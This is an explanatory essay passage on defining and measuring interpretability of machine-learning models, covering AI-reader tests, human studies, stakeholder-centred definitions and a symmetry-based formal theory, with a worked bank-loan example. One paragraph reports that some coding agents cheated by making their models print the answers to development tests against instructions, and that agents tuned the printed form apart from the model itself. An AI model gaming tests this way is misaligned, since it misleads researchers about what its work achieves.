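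The score is the share of 200 tests passed. In each test, a program generates data from a known formula, fits the model to the data and prints the fitted model as text. A language model, usually GPT-4o, receives only this text and a question about the fitted model. For the estate agent's linear formula, the question might be which feature matters most, what price the formula predicts for a particular home, or what floor area would bring the predicted price of a 20-year-old home to 300,000 (the answer is 90 square meters). The score can be used to compare different types of model, unlike the depth of a tree or the number of weights.

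Singh and colleagues then had coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent models that would do well on it. An agent starts with a file that defines a simple model and changes the code. It measures the new model's errors on 65 data sets and its score on 43 of the tests, then uses the results to decide what to try next. Nine such runs produced 467 models. The researchers kept the other 157 tests for the final comparison, shown here with each model's average rank for prediction error (0 is best and 1 is worst):

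| Model | Error rank | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a foundation model for tables | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, invented by Claude Code | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, invented by Codex | 0.36 | 80% |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.60–0.82 | 69% |
| Tree with eight final predictions | 0.60–0.82 | 66% |

HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o could answer about as many questions about it as about linear regression.

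The researchers also gave ten of the invented models to four data analysis agents, which worked on 13 data sets that human experts had already analyzed. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and graded them for correctness, completeness and clarity. Average grades rose by 73%, 47%, 32% and 8%, with the smallest gain for the strongest agent. When the researchers instead pointed agents to existing packages of interpretable models, the reported grades changed by less than 4%. Some of the improvement may reflect a style that GPT-4o tends to grade highly, since it graded these analyses and had also scored most of the models during their development.

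Some agents cheated by making their models print the answers to the 43 tests, though the instructions forbade it. These models did much worse on the other 157. A less obvious problem is that, for eight of the ten selected models, the agent optimized the printed form separately from the model itself. HingeEBM can print a single slope for a feature while using a more complicated function to predict. The estate agent's curve for building age, which falls for forty years and then rises, could appear as one small negative number. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies here too, because the printed text can differ from the model. The tests partly limit this, since some of the correct answers come from the model's real predictions.

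### Whether an AI reader can stand in for a person

Singh and colleagues did not test people, and they say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, uses an AI model's success at predicting another model to approximate how useful an explanation is to people, citing earlier work in which such success correlated with people's evaluations. But the medical students' ratings of a nearly useless decision tree suggest that people's evaluations of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they understand.

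Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models a similar task. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised a weaker AI reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, although their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The AI reader made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

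So a large benefit for an AI reader doesn't guarantee one for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI readers saw explanations from three models and people saw only GPT-4's. The AI readers could also decline to predict, so explanations may have raised their accuracy partly by making them answer more often. The explanations were also in ordinary prose, which may work differently from a printed formula or tree.

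An AI reader may also predict a model's outputs well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so a reader that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. On several data sets, the AI readers matched it more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the class names, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes. Explanations usually added little. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best explanation was one that only revealed which class each label stood for. The readers were all fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

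Singh and colleagues' tests are less open to this problem because they use invented data, which an AI reader can't know in advance. The scores were also fairly consistent across AI readers, with correlations of 0.83 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and 0.85 between GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. But agreement among AI readers is not evidence that people would agree with them.

### Memory limits and AI readers

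Rudin's argument that people can handle only about seven items concerns human memory. A language model can access the whole printed text at every step of its answer, so there is no obvious reason for its limit to be seven rules or weights, but length still seems to matter. The ten selected models often had a fixed limit on the size of their text, and existing models whose text grows with the data were among the worst on the 157 tests. In one comparison, GPT-4o passed 49% of the tests for an ordinary explainable boosting machine and 69% for an invented additive model with a more compact display.

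The number of features predicts success less clearly. These are the pass rates for some tests that asked for a prediction, averaged over all the models:

| Set of tests | Features in the data | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 43 used in development | 8 | 46% |
| The 43 used in development | 12, all relevant | 24% |
| The 43 used in development | 20, of which 4 relevant | 35% |
| The other 157 | 2–4 | 29% |
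| The other 157 | 7–9, all relevant | 90% |
| The other 157 | 10–18, of which 3–4 relevant | 58% |

In the second set, the tests with the fewest features were the hardest. There were only one to three tests of each kind, and they differed in other ways, so these figures can't establish a limit for GPT-4o or newer models. GPT-5.4 generally scored lower than GPT-4o, often because it declined to answer when the text lacked the information it needed, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. A low score can therefore mean that the text leaves something out rather than that it is too long.

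An agent that can run code can get predictions by running the model, however many features it has, instead of working them out from text. It would still need to recognize when a result makes no sense, as the readers of the pneumonia rules did with asthma and most of the technology company's data scientists failed to do with the spike at age 38. The 200 tests don't measure this ability, because their features have names like "x0" and no meaning that could make a result look wrong.

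## Definitions that start from people and their goals

Whether an AI reader that passes all 200 tests has understood a model depends on what interpretability means, and researchers have proposed several definitions that refer to particular people and what they want to do. A small example helps to compare them. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with two features:

score = income − 20 × missed payments

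Annual income is in thousands, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant who earns 45,000 and has missed one payment scores 25, so the bank refuses the loan. The formula has only two weights, so it would count as highly interpretable for everyone under a complexity proxy.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as being able to explain something to people in words they can follow. This doesn't settle how to tell whether people have followed, and they complain that researchers mostly rely on knowing it when they see it. Their main proposal therefore concerns evaluation, which they divide into three levels:

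| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the bank's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the work | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide on applications with and without the formula |
| Human-grounded | Anyone, including lay people | A simplified task | Online participants work out whether an applicant would get a loan |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A calculation | A program counts the weights |

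Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these tests to include a comparison with explanations written by people, since a formula achieves little if it helps loan officers less than a colleague's note does. Human-grounded tests are cheaper. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output.

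Under this scheme, the comparison of sixteen methods on 216 data sets was functionally grounded, and the experiments on alien meals and apartment prices were human-grounded. The sessions with faults planted in census data were closer to application-grounded evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim define to include experts doing a simplified part of their job.

They accept a proxy mainly when experiments with people have already validated it, but also when a method is still immature or an experiment would be unethical. Someone who claims that a new tree is more interpretable because it has fewer nodes should therefore be able to cite an experiment in which people did better with smaller trees.

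The number of weights partly meets this condition. It is a reasonable proxy for how well people can predict a model's output, since lay people predicted the output of a visible two-feature model of apartment prices better than that of an eight-feature one. The same experiments don't justify using it as a proxy for how well people notice a model's mistakes. A proxy validated on a simplified task is also useful only to the extent that performance on that task predicts performance on real ones. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite evidence that asking people to simulate a model is a poor way to predict how they will do in real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the links from proxies to simplified tasks, and from simplified tasks to real ones, as open problems.

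They also argue that some models don't need to be interpretable. Few people need to know how a machine sorts letters by postal code, because engineers have tested such machines thoroughly and mistakes do little harm. Interpretability is needed when people can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, a bank may want its decisions to be fair but be unable to list every kind of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at how the model decides.

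### Inferring interpretability from what people do

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a latent property, meaning that researchers can neither change nor measure it directly. They can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the weights or the design of the screen. They can also measure outcomes that it may affect, such as how well people debug the model or predict its output. On this view, the bank's two weights may influence interpretability, but the evidence for it is what loan officers do with them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues want to judge interpretability by users' behavior rather than the modeler's intuition.

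Psychologists usually infer a latent ability from results that rise and fall together. People who do well on one arithmetic test, for instance, tend to do well on another. The apartment experiments didn't produce that pattern. Displaying the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its price for an unusual apartment, so a single level of interpretability can't summarize both results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expect different factors to affect the outcomes in different ways. If so, it is safer to report each outcome separately than to treat them all as signs of one property.

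Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did try to estimate a latent quantity. They borrowed a method from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, that estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In its simplest form,

P(correct answer) = logistic(ability of the person + easiness of the question)

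where the logistic function converts any number into a probability. It converts 0 into 50% and 1 into about 73%. Someone with an ability of 0.5 would therefore answer a question with an easiness of 0.5 correctly 73% of the time, and one with an easiness of −0.5 only half the time. Dinu and colleagues added terms for the type of explanation, the number of features shown and the participant's background.

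The study recruited 796 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them ten pairs of bar charts. Each chart ranked the features of a model that priced Airbnb listings, and participants had to say which model in the pair would be more accurate on New York listings. One model had been trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, so the New York model was the right answer. The charts showed the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), SHAP scores for a black box, or random numbers as a placebo.

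| Explanation | Correct, 19 numeric features | Correct, with eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the numeric data, ridge regression did slightly better than the others. After the researchers added eight features, most of them categorical, ridge regression did worst and SHAP did best. The number of features in the chart, from one to 19, had no detectable effect. Which listing a question used mattered more than almost anything else, and averaging over questions would have hidden this.

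The placebo result casts doubt on all the scores in the table. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people often picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, which would have been right for six of the ten questions on the larger data set. That makes 60% a better baseline than 50% for SHAP's 69.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only whether a novice can tell from ranked features which of two models is more accurate. They also estimated the ability of the person, not the model. Their method can distinguish a hard question from a poor explanation, but it can't show that people who are good at this task would be good at catching a bank's mistakes.

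### Understanding enough for a purpose

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach call a system intelligible if its stakeholders can understand and monitor its behavior "to the extent necessary to achieve their goals". Stakeholders include anyone who builds, uses or regulates the system, or is affected by its decisions. The research group's web page, Microsoft's *Human-Centered Transparency & Intelligibility in AI*, uses almost the same wording but adds that people should be able to respond to the system. Being able to respond matters to, for example, an applicant who understands a refusal but cannot challenge it.

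Anyone who calls a system intelligible in this sense has to name the people and the goal, then test a hypothesis about them. For example, the claim that the bank's formula is intelligible is too vague to test. A testable version is that loan officers who see the formula will catch more mistaken refusals than officers who see only the score. An experiment that found no difference between the two groups would count against it.

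Some newer definitions also refer to people but require less. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding of something, and calls this a working definition rather than a measurement scale. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges interpretability research by the actions it makes possible, such as a safety audit, but acknowledges that some researchers defend it as basic science regardless of its uses. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's definition could also treat scientific knowledge as a goal, but it would then be hard to tell when someone had reached it. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is.

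A person's goal may also require understanding something other than the model. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a system for evaluating teachers whose rating of one teacher changed dramatically within a year. The system used only students' test scores. School administrators who knew this could have trusted it less without learning anything about its formula.

Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and others have proposed datasheets for data sets, which record why and how the data were collected, what they contain and how they have been processed. A datasheet might have helped the data scientists who accepted that 38-year-olds earn unusually high incomes. It could have recorded that an analyst had replaced missing ages with the average, which they could not have learned from simplifying the model.

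Performance metrics need explaining as well. In experiments by Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, lay people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. An overall figure can also hide where the errors are. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite an analysis which found that a commercial program for classifying gender in photographs was especially likely to misclassify women with short hair who wore no make-up and weren't smiling.

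They also distinguish two kinds of mental model. Someone with a structural mental model understands how a system works, while someone with a functional one can use it without necessarily knowing how it works. A driver who knows only that the brake pedal slows the car has a functional model, and a mechanic who knows how the brakes work has a structural one. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suspect that data scientists have at best functional models of tools such as SHAP, since few could accurately describe the charts these tools produce. They leave open the question of which people need which kind of model.

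The distinction also matters for tests of simulatability. A loan officer who has seen a hundred decisions may predict the next one well without seeing the formula. The officer's functional model could still fail on an unusual application, such as one from a rich person with many missed payments. A test that uses only ordinary cases therefore can't show that someone understands how the model works.

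### What people know and how they make sense of a model

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that job roles and a scale from novice to expert both describe stakeholders too crudely. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a model's predictions, for example, but they know different things and need different explanations.

"Beyond Expertise and Roles" describes people's knowledge as formal (learned from theory), instrumental (learned from using tools) or personal (learned from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A rejected loan applicant may know nothing about machine learning but know that a missed payment on file is a mistake.

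Suresh and colleagues describe people's needs separately from their knowledge. Most needs stem from the long-term goals of understanding a model and building trust in it. People pursue these goals through shorter-term objectives, such as debugging the model, justifying a decision or contesting one, and each objective involves specific tasks. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, a lawyer might look for discrimination to contest a refusal, and a developer might look for it to improve the model.

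The framework helps researchers describe whom they tested and on what, but it doesn't set how well someone must do a task for the model to count as interpretable. When Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers, 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, but only two described people's personal knowledge of it. Dividing participants into experts and novices hides such differences. In the small study of GAMs for bike rentals, for instance, the experts' field was machine learning or data analysis, and they may have known nothing special about bikes.

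In *Sensible AI*, Kaur and colleagues argue that better explanations alone will never be enough. They draw on sensemaking, Karl Weick's theory of how people in organizations deal with surprising events. According to Weick, people prefer interpretations that support their identity, and their colleagues influence what they conclude. People work out what they think by acting and by looking back on what happened, and other work keeps interrupting them. They notice some cues and miss others, and they stop looking once they have a plausible account, even if it is inaccurate.

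Based on these seven properties, Kaur and colleagues expect people to understand a model less well if they see an explanation before they have had time to think. This fits the apartment experiment, in which people who priced the homes first were no worse at correcting mistakes when the weights were visible. They also expect people who have a plausible explanation not to look for the accurate one, as seems to have happened with the spike at age 38. But Kaur and colleagues support these claims with illustrative stories and don't argue that the properties caused what happened in them. With seven properties to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits a failure afterwards, so the theory needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

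Their practical advice comes from organizations that must avoid accidents. For example, without switching to a smaller model, a hospital could have each member of a care team review a predicted diagnosis alone before they discuss it, and the software could show them patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis.

### Interpretability as a formal property

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that definitions like these give no method for building an interpretable model or verifying that a model is one. They agree that a person must be able to predict an interpretable model's output, but they don't think this is enough. Nobody can check every input, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. A person might also predict the output correctly without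 understanding what happens inside the model.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set out a full alternative. It starts with premises about a target user, who may be an expert, a group, an idealized person or another AI system. Their worked-out version assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and makes three demands on the model:

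- It must agree with the user about what each concept means.
- Its output must depend only on those concepts.
- It must combine them in a way that the user can reason about.

Barbiero and colleagues express each demand as a symmetry, meaning that something stays the same when something else changes. Shared meaning requires the model's score for a concept to rise whenever the user would say the concept applies more strongly. If the user thinks an enlarged apple is bigger, the model's score for size must go up. Dependence on concepts requires the output to stay the same under any change that leaves all the concepts the same. If a model recognizes apples by roundness and size, changing the picture's background must not change its output.

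The symmetry for reasoning depends on the user. Suppose that the user can reason only about straight-line effects. The model f must then satisfy

f(c) = ½ [f(c + d) + f(c − d)]

for every value c of a concept and every step d. The bank's formula passes. With one missed payment, incomes of 40 and 50 give scores of 20 and 30, whose average is 25, exactly the score for an income of 45. A formula that squared income would fail, because the average of 40² and 50² is 2,050, while 45² is 2,025.

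Each symmetry gives a number that is zero when a model satisfies it and positive when it doesn't. Designers can penalize violations during training, which encourages the symmetry without guaranteeing it, or build the model so that some violations are impossible. Different premises lead to different theories of interpretability, just as, in Barbiero and colleagues' comparison, changing Euclid's postulates leads to different geometries. Once the premises are fixed, they argue, how interpretable a model is is an objective, formal property that researchers can check without a user study. They would still use such studies to choose the premises and decide how to present a model.

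In one of their own checks, which needed no participants, the researchers made copies of an image with increasing amounts of red and tested whether three AI models that handle both images and text ranked the copies correctly. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the researchers swapped the positions of the two images being compared. Those models therefore don't share people's concept of red, regardless of how people judge their explanations.

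The theory also doesn't make simplicity a basic requirement. Barbiero and colleagues treat sparsity as one constraint that suits some users. They criticize linear models and decision trees for relying on the assumption that features already have the same meaning for the user as they do in the model. This is another form of Lipton's problem with engineered features.

Their boldest conclusion is that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. To test it, they trained small language models on simple stories. A model that used only 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, meaning it was far worse at predicting the next word. They closed most of the gap by adding a second component that could use any other information without interfering with the training of the first. But with that component switched on, the output can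 change when no concept does, which seems to contradict their own premise. With it switched off, the model was again about as inaccurate as the concepts-only one. The design makes it possible to extract an interpretable part from an accurate model, which is useful, but the whole model is not interpretable in their original sense.

Barbiero and colleagues disagree with Doshi-Velez and Kim less than they appear to. A formal check derived from premises about users is a functionally grounded evaluation, and its value depends on whether someone has validated those premises with people. Barbiero and colleagues assume their premises without testing them on users.

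The two-feature apartment model would satisfy the theory for a user who reasons linearly. It was linear, its output depended only on bathrooms and square feet, and participants presumably understood those features as the model used them. Yet people who saw its weights were worse at rejecting its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Barbiero and colleagues could reply that catching mistakes requires another premise. That may be true, but researchers would have to study people to identify it.

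### Comparing results from different users

If interpretability depends on the user and the goal, two studies with different users may not be comparable. Dinu and colleagues complain that researchers use so many definitions that comparing new systems is difficult, if not impossible, without a new experiment. Liao and colleagues find that studies of explanation systems choose their measures inconsistently, which hinders the growth of knowledge. A formal measure would avoid this problem, since anyone could compute it for any model.

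The objection is reasonable, but it applies more to vague definitions than to user-relative ones. Medical researchers can compare treatments even though a drug may work for adults and not for children, because they report which patients they treated and for what. Proxies are also less comparable than they seem. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

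They propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and the measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a decision tree with a depth of less than four helps doctors identify young patients with pneumonia. Given enough cells, a program could look for hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, much as a website recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes, and then predict which method would suit a new task. But filling a table of just ten tasks and ten methods would take 100 experiments, many of them with doctors or lawyers, and nobody knows how many cells a useful prediction would need.

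A survey by Liao and colleagues suggests that researchers might be able to group tasks by purpose. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for several purposes in one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The ratings depended significantly on the purpose but not on the application. The experts rated compactness above completeness for assessing what a system can do (4.00 versus 3.23), but below it for auditing a system (3.03 versus 4.37). When the researchers added ratings from 32 online workers, compactness came second to last overall.

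The survey recorded opinions about explanations, not how well people performed with a model. If performance followed the same pattern as those opinions, a result about auditing loans might carry over to auditing medical software. However, with about seven experts for each application, the survey could have missed real differences between applications.

### One formula and three people

The bank's formula shows how much the choice of user and goal changes what would count as evidence. Counting its weights gives the same answer for everyone who deals with it, and most people could probably learn to calculate a score. Their goals call for different tests:

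| Person | Goal | A hypothesis that could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer at the lender | Justify refusals and know when to overrule one | Officers who see the formula overrule more mistaken refusals than officers who see only the decision |
| Data scientist | Find faults in the model | Data scientists who see the formula find a planted fault more often than those who see only predictions |
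| Rejected applicant | Get a loan or contest the refusal | Applicants who see the formula choose a workable next step more often than those who get a short reason |

The formula helps the officer explain a decision. The missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, and without it the score would have been 45. US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report that the financial industry relies mainly on models simple enough to be their own explanation. The formula is less helpful for deciding when to overrule it. It treats a payment missed during a hospital stay like any other, and an officer who finds the arithmetic convincing may not think to ask why the payment was missed.

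Suppose the bank recorded zero missed payments for everyone whose history it couldn't find. Some of these people are bad payers, so the model gives missed payments too little weight. The data scientist can't tell from the number −20 that it should have been −30. To find the fault, they need to know how the bank prepared its data, or to see that the model makes unusually many mistakes on people whose history is missing. A datasheet or a breakdown of errors would probably help more than removing one of the two features.

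The applicant may not need the formula. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suggest that someone in this position may prefer a counterfactual explanation, in this case that an income of 50,000 would have been enough, but that a data scientist would find it less useful for debugging. Although the applicant can't undo a missed payment, they can dispute one that was recorded by mistake, and to do that they only need to see what the bank has on file.

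The formal theory would reveal a different problem. The applicant might take "income" to mean the household's income, while the bank counts only the applicant's own. If the applicant's partner got a raise of 5,000, the applicant would expect to qualify, but the score would stay at 25. The formula would then not meet the requirement of shared meaning, even though the applicant could do the arithmetic. To discover this, the bank would have to ask applicants what they think "income" means.
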